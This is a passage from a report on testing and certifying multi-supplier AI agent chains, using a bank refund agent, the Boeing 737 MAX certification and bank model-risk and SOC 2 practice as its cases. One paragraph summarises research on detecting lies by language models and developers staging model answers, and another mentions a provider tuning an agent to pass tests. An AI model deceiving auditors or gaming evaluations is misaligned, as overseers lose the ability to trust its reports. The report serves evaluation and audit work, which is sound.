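Fault robustness compares accuracy with and without the faults:

R = min(accuracy with faults / normal accuracy, 1)

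The laboratory should report an agent's normal accuracy along with its score, because an agent whose accuracy falls from 95% to 76% and one whose accuracy falls from 50% to 40% both score 0.8.

Most of the 15 models scored close to 1, but the test was milder than its fault rate suggests. Rabanser and colleagues injected a fault into each call with probability 0.2. According to their pseudocode, the test program itself then retried the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The fault therefore reached the agent on only 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Nine-tenths of the faults were also obvious, such as timeouts and error messages. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injects wrong content as well as delays and badly formatted replies, using MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. It concludes that scale does not bring fault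 tolerance.

Silent faults are harder to notice. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) made tools in τ-bench return plausible but false information. In one case, an airline's tool reported that it had changed a booking when it had not. The agent could discover this by rereading the booking, but some agents checked only after telling the customer about the change, and others never checked.

In 44 of 1,191 runs with injected faults, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected information in only 17 of these runs, and came too late in the other 27. An agent that ignored evidence it had needs better reasoning, while one that acted before looking needs a rule that makes it check first. To tell these failures apart, the laboratory has to record when contrary evidence appeared and when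 the agent first used the information, as well as whether the customer received a false answer.

Crashes are especially dangerous for refunds because the agent may have no record of whether the money has moved. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed the program around an agent at chosen moments and then repeated the request. Each of three simple set-ups repeated the action in 117 of 200 such cases, while a set-up with full safeguards never did. The safeguards included a fixed identifier for each action, which let the receiving system detect a repeat, and a check of that system's records after a crash.

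When Xu switched off only the check, the program still did not repeat any actions, but after all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, it could not determine whether the action had happened. At the bank, the customer would not get two refunds, but nobody could confirm that she had received one. A test for double refunds alone would miss this.

Xu's method carries over to a payments company, but the rates do not, because the target was a small test database of alerts, tickets and cases. Xu kept a record of what happened at the target, separate from the program's own log. The laboratory should likewise read the practice account directly, since the agent's log may be wrong in the cases that matter.

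### Tracing a failure to a component

Errors in a chain are often not visible at the step where they occur. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts ordinary programs, which usually stop with an error message, with agents that make a bad decision early and show its effects many steps later.

*Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) describes how Adobe evaluates an assistant that answers marketers' questions from product documents and company data. Adobe grades each error by what the user can do about it. The most serious errors are wrong answers that look right, followed by visibly wrong answers that the user can't fix by rephrasing the question, and then by those that rephrasing does fix. Because reviewers would disagree about such broad categories, they answer a series of narrower questions, and a decision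 tree combines their answers with decisions that the assistant made along the way. Adobe's experts also try difficult questions and report the errors, which helps to show whether the document search failed, the model invented something, or the documentation had a gap.

A similar list for the dispute agent might run as follows, with the first "no" pointing to the likely cause:

1. Does the bank's policy cover the case? If not, the gap is in the bank's own documents.
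2. Did the search return the right passage? If not, suspect the search company.
3. Did the model propose the right refund from that passage? If not, suspect the model or its instructions.
4. Did the code send the refund that the model proposed? If not, suspect the provider.
5. Did the account change by that amount? If not, suspect the payments tool or the units that the code used.

The Adobe study gives no error rates for individual components, so it doesn't show how often reviewers assign errors correctly. It also describes an in-house programme at one company with access to its own system. An outside laboratory could answer the second and third questions only if it could see the retrieved passages and the model's proposal.

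Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much this information helps. They collected 220 failures from three agent systems, had experts label the component and step responsible for each, and then asked language models to find both.

| What the model could use | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of each step | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace, with inputs and system description | 65.9% | 30.3% |
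| Full trace, plus the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains why the score for identifying the right component is always at least as high as the score for identifying the right step. One component may act many times, so a model can identify the right component but the wrong step. Even with a full trace, models attributed a third of the failures to the wrong component. The models that Chen and colleagues name all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But some failures leave too little evidence for anyone to attribute them. In an older collection of 184 failures with output-only logs, developers could not reliably attribute at least 21%.

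Human experts did not always agree either, partly because responsibility depends on what each component was supposed to do. Chen and colleagues blame the step at which failure became inevitable, which may come after the first mistake. Under this rule, if the model proposes the wrong refund and a checker whose job is to catch such errors lets it through, the checker is responsible. A supplier could reasonably object, so the companies should agree on the rule before the test.

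Rerunning the chain with one change gives stronger evidence. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes methods that alter an intermediate result to see whether the failure disappears. The laboratory could replace the retrieved passage with the correct one and run the dispute again. A single success would prove little, because the agent might have succeeded anyway. If the agent normally fails on this dispute 60% of the time, five successes in a row would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, and the laboratory could reasonably attribute the failure to the original passage.

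### What each level of access can support

The laboratory's conclusions depend on what it can see. Each row below includes the access in the rows above it.

| Access | Claims it can support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How often the whole chain fails on the tested mix of disputes | Which component caused a failure, and which versions were running |
| Traces and logs | Where many of the failures began, and whether the agent ignored contrary evidence | Whether the logs are complete |
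| Configuration and code | Which versions and permissions the result applies to, and whether a limit in code covers every refund | How the model will interpret an unfamiliar dispute |
| Model internals | Better evidence on whether a model is lying or an owner has staged its answers | How the other five components behave |

Deeper access is not always the most useful thing for an auditor to negotiate for. Goyal and colleagues varied an auditor's access, its number of queries and the size of the neural network used to analyse the answers. More queries and a larger network improved estimates of how differently a model treats two groups of people more than deeper access did. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Access to a single internal layer gave most of the benefit in detecting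 lies by four large language models.

The first two experiments used small models that the researchers had trained themselves, and none of the experiments concerned refunds. But estimating a failure rate resembles the first task more than the others. If the model company refuses to reveal its model's internals, the laboratory can probably still measure how often the agent fails by running more disputes. Extra disputes would help much less if the laboratory suspected the company of showing testers something different from what customers get.

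*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise argues that the depth of access should match the assurance the reader wants, and that auditors working at lower levels will have to take some claims on trust.

### The report and the next test

Owotogbe and colleagues want an audit to state what the auditor could and could not inspect, for how long, and how each restriction limits the conclusion. For the dispute agent, an invented statement might read:

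> We ran 590 disputes through a copy of configuration 14 between 2 and 6 November 2026, and the agent mishandled five. With 95% confidence, it fails on fewer than 2% of disputes in a similar mix. We read the provider's code and logs, and the search company's logs. The model, hosting and filter companies gave us no access, so we cannot confirm which model version answered, and we could not find the cause of two of the five failures. We tested refunds only in the payments company's practice environment.

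The report should also list the test data, the marking method, the failures and any remaining risks. People are likely to shorten even a careful statement when they repeat it. If the provider's advertising reduces it to "independently tested, 98% reliable", the bank should go back to the full text.

The events that void the provider's certificate, such as a new model version or a new permission, should also lead to a new test. Owotogbe and colleagues also list failures in real use, newly reported attack methods, changes to safeguards and a planned interval as reasons to retest. After each event, the laboratory should work out which of its conclusions are affected. A new filter version could change how many harmless messages the agent blocks, but it would not affect a limit on refunds in the provider's code. Someone also needs to tell the laboratory about changes. Otherwise, the first sign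 of a change may be a live failure rate that no longer matches the rate found in testing.

Adobe's practice suggests how to reduce the work of retesting. Adobe keeps a set of real questions that no development team may use before the final evaluation, and refreshes it every quarter. To check that a new feature has not damaged existing ones, it replays stored questions and has human reviewers focus on those where an answer or an internal decision has changed. The laboratory could do the same with disputes, as long as it keeps them secret from the provider, which might otherwise tune the agent to pass. It would have to replay each dispute several times both before and after the change, because two runs can differ even when every component is the same.

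## What does aviation show about makers certifying their own products?

An airliner contains parts from many companies, but one company is responsible for the whole aircraft, and its own employees do much of the work of certifying it. The results are mostly very good. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of an inquiry by American experts and nine other aviation authorities, cited one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years, and one passenger death on American airlines in more than ten years. The inquiry took place because two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

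### One certificate for the whole aircraft

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for a design and then an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft built to it. The manufacturer applies for the type certificate and must show that the design meets the rules through analysis, tests or both, regardless of who made the parts. The manufacturer also controls the configuration. The approved design lists each part and software version, so a supplier can't simply start shipping a different one.

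The safety analysis starts with the aircraft and works down to the parts. Engineers list what the aircraft has to do, work out how each function could fail, and classify each failure by its effect on the flight. The classification determines how rare the failure must be.

| Class | Typical effect | Most that the target allows |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
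| Major | Reduced control or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, perhaps some serious injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion target comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident from system faults per ten million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives one in a billion hours for each. The target therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the aircraft as a whole.

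No feasible amount of testing can demonstrate a rate that low, so manufacturers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours. A function that relies on that sensor alone fails just as often, which is 10,000 times the target rate for catastrophic failures. If the function fails only when two independent sensors are wrong in the same hour, it fails once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of false readings have a cause that affects both sensors, such as ice, it fails about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the target rate. Engineers therefore have to look for common causes separately. They also follow a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

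Software doesn't wear out, so engineers can't use the usual method to calculate its failure rate. Instead, the hazard's classification determines how rigorously the company must develop the software. The industry standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would be minor. Classifying a hazard too low therefore leads to both a looser target and less scrutiny.

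### Approving a part and approving its installation

Some parts get limited approval of their own. A technical standard order is an FAA minimum standard for one type of equipment, such as a seat or a radio. A company whose product meets the standard can get permission to make it, but that permission doesn't cover installing it in an aircraft. To get the separate approval needed for installation, the installer must show that the part works with that aircraft's power supply, wiring and other equipment. Engines have their own type certificates, but the aircraft manufacturer still has to show that the engine and airframe work together.

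The FAA treats reusable software similarly. For example, the supplier of an operating system for flight computers can have the FAA accept its evidence once and reuse it in later projects. The supplier must state its assumptions and list the checks it leaves to the company installing the software. This closely resembles the conditional certificate for the bank's dispute agent, except that in aviation somebody has to show that the conditions hold before the aircraft can carry passengers.

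The 737 MAX shows why approving the parts isn't enough. It had larger engines than its predecessor, in redesigned casings. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, says early tests and analysis showed that they tended to push the nose up in some conditions. The problem came from putting the engines on that airframe, not from a fault in the engines themselves.

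Separately approved parts can also give pilots inconsistent information. Some MAX aircraft had a head-up display, which shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight, made by a company other than Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not establish whether this display included three warnings that appear when the instruments disagree. If it did not, the two pilots could see different alerts.

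### Manufacturers' staff who act for the regulator

The FAA lets a manufacturer's own staff make some certification findings on the agency's behalf, a practice called delegation. Most aviation authorities do this, because manufacturers employ many of the people who understand the designs. The findings have the force of a regulator's decision, even though the staff who make them are, in conformity assessment terms, first-party.

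About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated unit at the time of the inquiry. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and covered all of Boeing's airliner programmes. The FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans and added others later. It initially kept control of safety documents about the software that contributed to both crashes, but later delegated those too.

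### The 737 MAX

That software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the aircraft's angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a small adjustable wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing already used a version on a military tanker. On the MAX, Boeing originally meant it for high speeds, but in March 2016 extended it to low speeds to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall.

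The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used readings from only one. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that in 2015 a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

It classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest class. This depended on four assumptions about pilots, all consistent with FAA rules and guidance:

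- They would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with the ordinary controls.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing assumed that a pilot would take one second to notice the problem and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which a pilot could easily overcome. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support these times, and in a NASA experiment airline pilots had taken much longer, even when they expected the event. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result, and no rule required it to.

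For some less common flight conditions, Boeing classified the same failure as "hazardous", with a target of one in ten million. It multiplied the system's failure rate by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be flying in those conditions, so the system itself had to meet a target of only one in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for meeting failure targets.

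Boeing tested its assumptions about pilots by moving the stabilizer in a simulator as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But the testers did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause this movement. On a real aircraft, the same reading would also set off the stick shaker, a stall warning that rattles the control column, and messages that the two sides' airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. These warnings, missing from the test, would make the stabilizer movement harder to recognise.

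The safety analysis also covered an older version of the software. It was based on Revision C of the requirements, which covered only high-speed flight. Revision D added low-speed flight, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The international inquiry found no documented risk analysis of MCAS after Revision C, and the reason was that Boeing considered high-speed flight the critical case.

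Pilots knew nothing about any of this. Hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful low-speed version of MCAS, the company asked the FAA to let it remove the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the new version.

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia flew with a newly installed sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit worked out that the crew should cut power to the stabilizer motor, and they landed safely. The captain afterwards reported several warnings but not this remedy. The next day, a different crew on the same aircraft countered more than 20 nose-down movements before losing control, and all 189 people on board died.

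On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX read about 59 degrees higher than the one on the other side. The crew cut power to the stabilizer, but the nose was already too low for the aircraft to fly level without constant force on the controls. They apparently restored power, and MCAS activated again. All 157 people on board died. The crews on the three flights each responded differently, and none as Boeing had assumed.

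### What the reviews found

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents it submitted. Many of these documents were revisions of papers for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several files. The FAA had some information about MCAS, but it was split among separate groups, none of which could easily see its importance.

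Boeing's analysis of sensor failures had a similar gap. It covered only the worst case, in which one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. That case was already catastrophic before Boeing added MCAS, so the company didn't redo the analysis and missed how dangerous a single false reading had become.

The FAA had certified the MAX as a change to the original 737, which dates from 1967. For such changes, the rules require a new assessment only of the altered areas and whatever they affect. The inquiry found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, but that it worked for individual changes and not for their combined effects, so an aircraft could comply with the rules and still be unsafe.

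The inquiry also reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated staff, who had to try to resolve problems within the company before taking them to FAA specialists. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey obtained by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 39% of the delegated staff who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Staff who felt pressure may have been more likely to respond, or less likely because they were afraid. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but the survey figures came from Boeing.

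The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It made seven recommendations to the FAA:

1. Require Boeing to consider every alert that could accompany a failure when it assesses the MAX, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary.
2. Require the same for all other airliners with American type certificates.
3. Encourage foreign regulators to look for the problem in their own processes.
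4. Develop sound methods for testing assumptions about how pilots respond to failures.
5. Make those methods part of the certification rules.
6. Develop standards for cockpit systems that help pilots identify the most urgent problem.
7. Require airliners to have such systems.

### Was delegation to blame?

According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, how much certification work a regulator delegates to a manufacturer does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator is adequately engaged. On the Boeing 737 MAX, however, the FAA knew too little about the flight-control software MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. The review team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

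A 2021 government audit also put some of the blame on the regulator. It found that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

The House committee was more critical of delegation. It documented four cases in which Boeing's delegated staff failed to represent the FAA's interests, though not every case broke FAA rules. In 2013, one of these employees agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the meeting minutes, calling MCAS new might mean "a greater certification and training impact".

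Giving all the work back to the FAA would not have solved everything. The committee found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, and the FAA's 24 engineers could not have done the work of a unit of 1,500. The MAX is also only one case, and none of these reviews compared delegated designs with designs the FAA had checked itself. The evidence suggests delegation is dangerous when the regulator understands too little to question the manufacturer, and when the manufacturer's staff have reasons not to volunteer what they know.

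### Reforms since 2019

The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and never moves the stabilizer further than the pilots can counter.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addresses the main faults in the MCAS case. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and the FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf. The FAA must also check the assumptions about human behaviour itself before delegating findings on critical design features.

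The Act also required an expert review of delegation. According to the *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (FAA, 2024), the panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone. The FAA agreed with all of them and says it is tracking whether each one is carried out.

Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10* explains that in 2022 Congress waived a deadline for new cockpit-alert standards on the last two MAX models. In return, Boeing proposed improvements that include a third, calculated angle-of-attack value and a way to switch off false stall and overspeed warnings. Existing aircraft must have the approved improvements within three years of the MAX 10's certification. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) says the new system makes false readings less likely and replaces an extensive checklist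 with a simpler one.

The FAA (2026) approved the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after almost a decade of review. This time the agency carried out or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and alerts. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that the MAX 10 was approved on 20 October, which sets an October 2029 deadline for the older aircraft.

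Meanwhile, Boeing has regained some of the powers it lost.

| Date | FAA decision |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Stops Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft |
| 2022 | Does the same for the 787 because of production faults; renews Boeing's wider delegation for three years, not the five it wanted |
| May 2025 | Renews the delegation for another three years |
| September 2025 | Lets Boeing issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weekly with the FAA |
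| July 2026 | Lets Boeing issue them for all MAX and 787 aircraft |

Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks, which allowed an unusually direct comparison between a maker and its regulator. The FAA (2026) said that over eight months, findings on production quality were comparable whichever of them issued the certificates. Its announcement gave no figures, and Boeing knew its certification powers depended on the result.

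We can also learn little from the comparison about delegated design work. An airworthiness certificate comes at the end of production, when the inspector checks that the aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to operate. That design included MCAS, so even a perfect inspection of every new MAX would not have revealed the flaw in MCAS.

Production pressure, one of the committee's main concerns, persists. After a panel blew off a MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing to producing 38 MAX aircraft a month. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the agency raised the limit to 42 in 2025 and backed an increase to 47 in 2026.

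### What carries over to AI chains

The dispute agent's provider could adopt aviation's top-down approach almost unchanged. It would start with outcomes such as an emptied account or a wrongly refused refund, classify them by the harm they cause, and only then decide what each component has to do. It could require that no failure of a single component, however rare, can empty an account.

In some ways, the provider's job is easier than Boeing's. The provider can test its claimed failure rate directly, and an unsure agent can hand a case to staff, while an aircraft can't stop in flight. But handing over is safe only if the staff respond as the provider assumes. A fair test would reproduce everything they would face in a real failure. If the document search fails, for example, they might receive hundreds of cases at once, each with the same wrong policy passage attached.

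Aviation's fixed configurations are harder to copy. Boeing controlled its software versions, yet its analysis didn't cover the version it delivered. The dispute agent's provider could end up in the same position without changing anything itself, if a supplier made a change without announcing it.

Aviation's calculations also depend on parts with a long record. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor fails because the same design has flown for many years in similar conditions. Developers may replace a language model within months, before it has built up such a record. Engineers also can't trace each requirement to particular weights in the model, as aviation software standards call for with code.

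AI has no equivalent of aviation's accident investigations. Under Annex 13 to the international convention on civil aviation, the country where an accident happens must investigate it, and the country where the aircraft was designed can take part. The NTSB examined Boeing's analysis under this rule after crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and its recommendations also covered other manufacturers' aircraft. Investigators had flight recorder data on each movement of the stabilizer. By contrast, the outside investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in depended on OpenAI's consent and on terms it had agreed to. The bank could get some of the same protection by contract if each supplier agreed to keep detailed logs and open them to an independent investigator after a serious failure.

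Aviation also changes slowly. A design that stays the same for years builds up evidence about its safety, and an investigator's findings still apply to the aircraft in service. AI companies would lose much of their products' value if each new model took a decade to approve. Slow approval also harms safety, because it rewards companies for presenting new features as small changes to old ones, as Boeing did with MCAS. A provider that has to pay for a new test after every "significant" change would have the same incentive. The dispute agent's certificate reduces this incentive by listing the specific changes that void it.

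## What does finance show about checking models and suppliers?

Banks change their models far more often than manufacturers change airliner designs, and they buy many models from companies that won't explain how the models work. Bank supervisors have dealt with both problems for years. Their methods include review by staff who didn't build the model, auditors' reports on suppliers, stress tests that use the regulator's own models, and staged attacks on live systems.

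### Staff who challenge the model

Banks use models to decide whom to lend to, value investments and detect fraud. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance called SR 11-7 on the risks of relying on such models. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, adopted the guidance in 2017, and all three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026.

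The new version, SR 26-2, keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a model critically and can get it changed. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), these experts need enough knowledge to find the model's weaknesses, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to be heard. The employee who asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor evidently lacked that standing at Boeing.

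Suppose the model predicts which borrowers will default. The reviewers first ask whether its design, assumptions and data suit that purpose. They then compare its predictions with which borrowers defaulted, and keep checking as the economy and the bank's customers change. Validation normally comes before the model's first use. If the bank can't wait, it can restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely in the meantime. The agencies also want banks to consider their models together, including how they depend on each other and whether they share data, assumptions or methods.

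A separate review team doesn't guarantee a good review. JPMorgan Chase had one when its traders in London lost about $6.2 billion in 2012. That January, the team approved a new model for estimating how much the traders' office could lose in a day, and the reported risk fell by about half. The bank's inquiry found that the model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of by their average, which halves the result. The office had exceeded its risk limit under the old model and had pressed the reviewers to hurry.

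The public can't tell how typical this was, because banks keep their validation reports private and supervisors treat examination findings as confidential.

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for not following it, although they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

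More importantly for the dispute agent, SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. It also excludes software that only applies fixed rules. The guidance therefore doesn't cover the agent as a whole, its language model or the refund limit in the provider's code. It might cover the search company's ranking method, and also the safety filter if the filter only classifies text. A bank could follow the guidance by validating these two components without validating the language model that interprets the customer's story. The agencies tell banks to rely on their general risk management for that model.

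American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objects that bankers now have to sort out many AI problems themselves. In April, the OCC said that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI. On 4 November 2026, it issued a framework for its own examiners, which covers AI agents but, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains, creates no enforceable standards either. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI in general.)

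The framework ranks systems by the harm they could do, not by how advanced they are. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents (OCC, 2026). By that standard, an agent that pays refunds deserves close attention. Examiners may also consider whether the bank has adapted its validation to models that a supplier updates continuously.

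### When a vendor keeps its model secret

Banks often can't see a vendor's code, data or methods, but under SR 26-2 they should still understand the model's design and performance and monitor its results. They can validate the product themselves or hire someone else to do it. The more specific 2011 guidance suggested relying more on sensitivity analysis, which changes one input at a time, and on benchmarking, which compares the model with an alternative. It also called for a plan in case the vendor withdraws the model.

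To test the dispute agent, the bank could change only the date of a purchase and see whether the agent still offers a refund when the purchase is past the deadline in the bank's policy. It could also compare the agent's decisions with those of experienced staff and a model from another family on the same disputes. These tests would reveal some of the agent's mistakes, but they would not show whether the model company had trained the model on the test cases.

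The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023) covers suppliers of all kinds and tells banks to match their scrutiny to the risk and complexity of each relationship. A bank that can't get the information it wants should document what is missing, work out what risk that creates, and consider how to reduce it.

In practice, banks often can't get the information they need to check suppliers. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), written with three other industry groups, draws on a meeting of banks, technology companies and current and former regulators. Participants said that large suppliers can refuse requests for test results, performance data or audit rights because the bank has few alternatives. Small suppliers may fail to answer because they don't know what banks have to ask. Banks find it useful to show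 suppliers the relevant passage of the 2023 guidance, and some fear losing this leverage if regulators make the guidance less detailed.

The industry groups want supervisors not to penalise banks for failing to get information that no supplier will sell them. They also want a bank's duties to cover only the companies it has contracts with. The bank would check how the dispute agent's provider manages its suppliers, but it would not check the model company itself. Both requests are understandable, but the groups represent banks and financial technology companies, which would benefit from lighter duties. If regulators granted both, a bank could meet every expectation while using a model that nobody outside the model company had examined.

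In exchange, the groups suggest judging banks more by their "circuit breakers", meaning their ability to notice a failure, isolate the system and switch to another supplier or to manual work. The dispute agent's fallback of sending every case to staff would count as a circuit breaker, as long as the bank keeps enough trained people to handle them.

### What an auditor's report leaves out

A bank usually asks each supplier for a SOC 2 report instead of inspecting the supplier itself. For the report, an independent accountant examines the supplier's controls (safeguards such as removing access when an employee leaves) under standards set by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. Every report covers security, and the supplier can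 add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

Most service companies have suppliers of their own, which accountants call subservice organisations. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* describes two ways a company can deal with them in an audit. Under the inclusive method, the auditor tests the controls at both companies and gives an opinion on both. Under the carve-out method, the auditor leaves the supplier out, and the report lists the controls that the supplier is assumed to operate. With either method, the report also lists controls that customers are expected to operate.

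The inclusive method needs the supplier's cooperation. Schellman, an audit firm, advises carving out a supplier whose full cooperation isn't assured. Lorraine's *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*, a guide for companies preparing these reports, says the inclusive method is not common.

Actual reports show how much a carve-out can remove from an examination. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers METR, which investigated OpenAI's agents, but carves out Amazon's hosting. Exa, a search company that could plausibly supply an agent like the bank's, carves out its suppliers of computing, storage and processing, and its auditor states that the examination did not include their services.

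Suppose the dispute agent's provider gets a clean Type 2 report using the carve-out method. It might cover the chain as follows (the controls are invented):

| Company | What the auditor does | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Tests it | A second programmer approves every change to the code |
| Model company | Assumes it | Only authorised staff can replace a model |
| Hosting company | Assumes it | Each customer's data stays separate |
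| Search company | Assumes it | Only the bank can change its policy documents |
| Payments company | Assumes it | The system records every refund |
| Filter company | Assumes it | Staff test each update before release |
| Bank | Assumes it | Managers remove access from staff who leave |

The auditor has tested controls at one of the agent's six component suppliers, counting the provider itself. The clean opinion depends on conditions, most of which the auditor hasn't checked. The bank may see only the word "clean" on the first page and miss the conditions, which appear many pages later.

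The bank can fill some of the gaps by collecting the suppliers' own reports. The model company probably has one. OpenAI offers customers a Type 2 report on its products through its *Trust Portal*, and Salesforce passes on OpenAI's *SOC 2 Report* to its customers under confidentiality terms. The bank then has to check that a supplier's auditor tested every control the provider's auditor assumed, for the same service and over the same months. It also has to check that the provider operates the controls each supplier expects of its customers.

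This work grows quickly. If each of the five suppliers has carved out two suppliers of its own, the bank needs one report for the provider, five for its suppliers and ten for theirs, or 16 in total, to see two levels down. Several of those ten may cover the same cloud company, in which case the bank has less to read but the chain has a shared point of failure.

The bank could have 16 clean reports and still not know how often the agent pays the wrong refund. The mix-up of dollars and cents, for example, can happen even if every company's staff follow every listed procedure. Processing integrity is the most relevant category, because it covers whether processing is complete and accurate. But it is optional, and the auditor tests the controls meant to keep processing accurate instead of measuring a failure rate on a representative set of disputes.

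An examination doesn't have to carve suppliers out. A comparison published by the US Department of Labor (2022) describes another AICPA examination, for cybersecurity, in which a company's management is responsible for all the controls in its programme, including those that outside companies operate. The AI equivalent would make the provider responsible for the whole dispute agent, though the provider would still need its suppliers' help to produce the evidence.

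Auditors can also do poor work. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a company that automates compliance work, of producing fake evidence and sending customers to auditors who approved reports without proper checks (deepdelver, *Delve*, 2026). Delve denies this, saying that independent auditors are responsible for the audit opinions and that its supposedly pre-filled evidence was only standard templates (IANS Research, *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance*, 2026). If the allegations are true, hundreds of companies may have relied on worthless reports.

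The AICPA has found that some accounting firms rely too heavily on compliance platforms for SOC 2 reports (Journal of Accountancy, *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, 2026). The signs include reports on different clients with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Accounting firms review each other's work, but a reviewer can't detect this copying from a single SOC 2 file. The AICPA now tells reviewers who suspect it to compare several files, often about five, from different partners at the firm. The AICPA doesn't say how many reports have these faults. The company being examined normally pays the examiner, as with credit ratings.

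### The regulator's models and the bank's own

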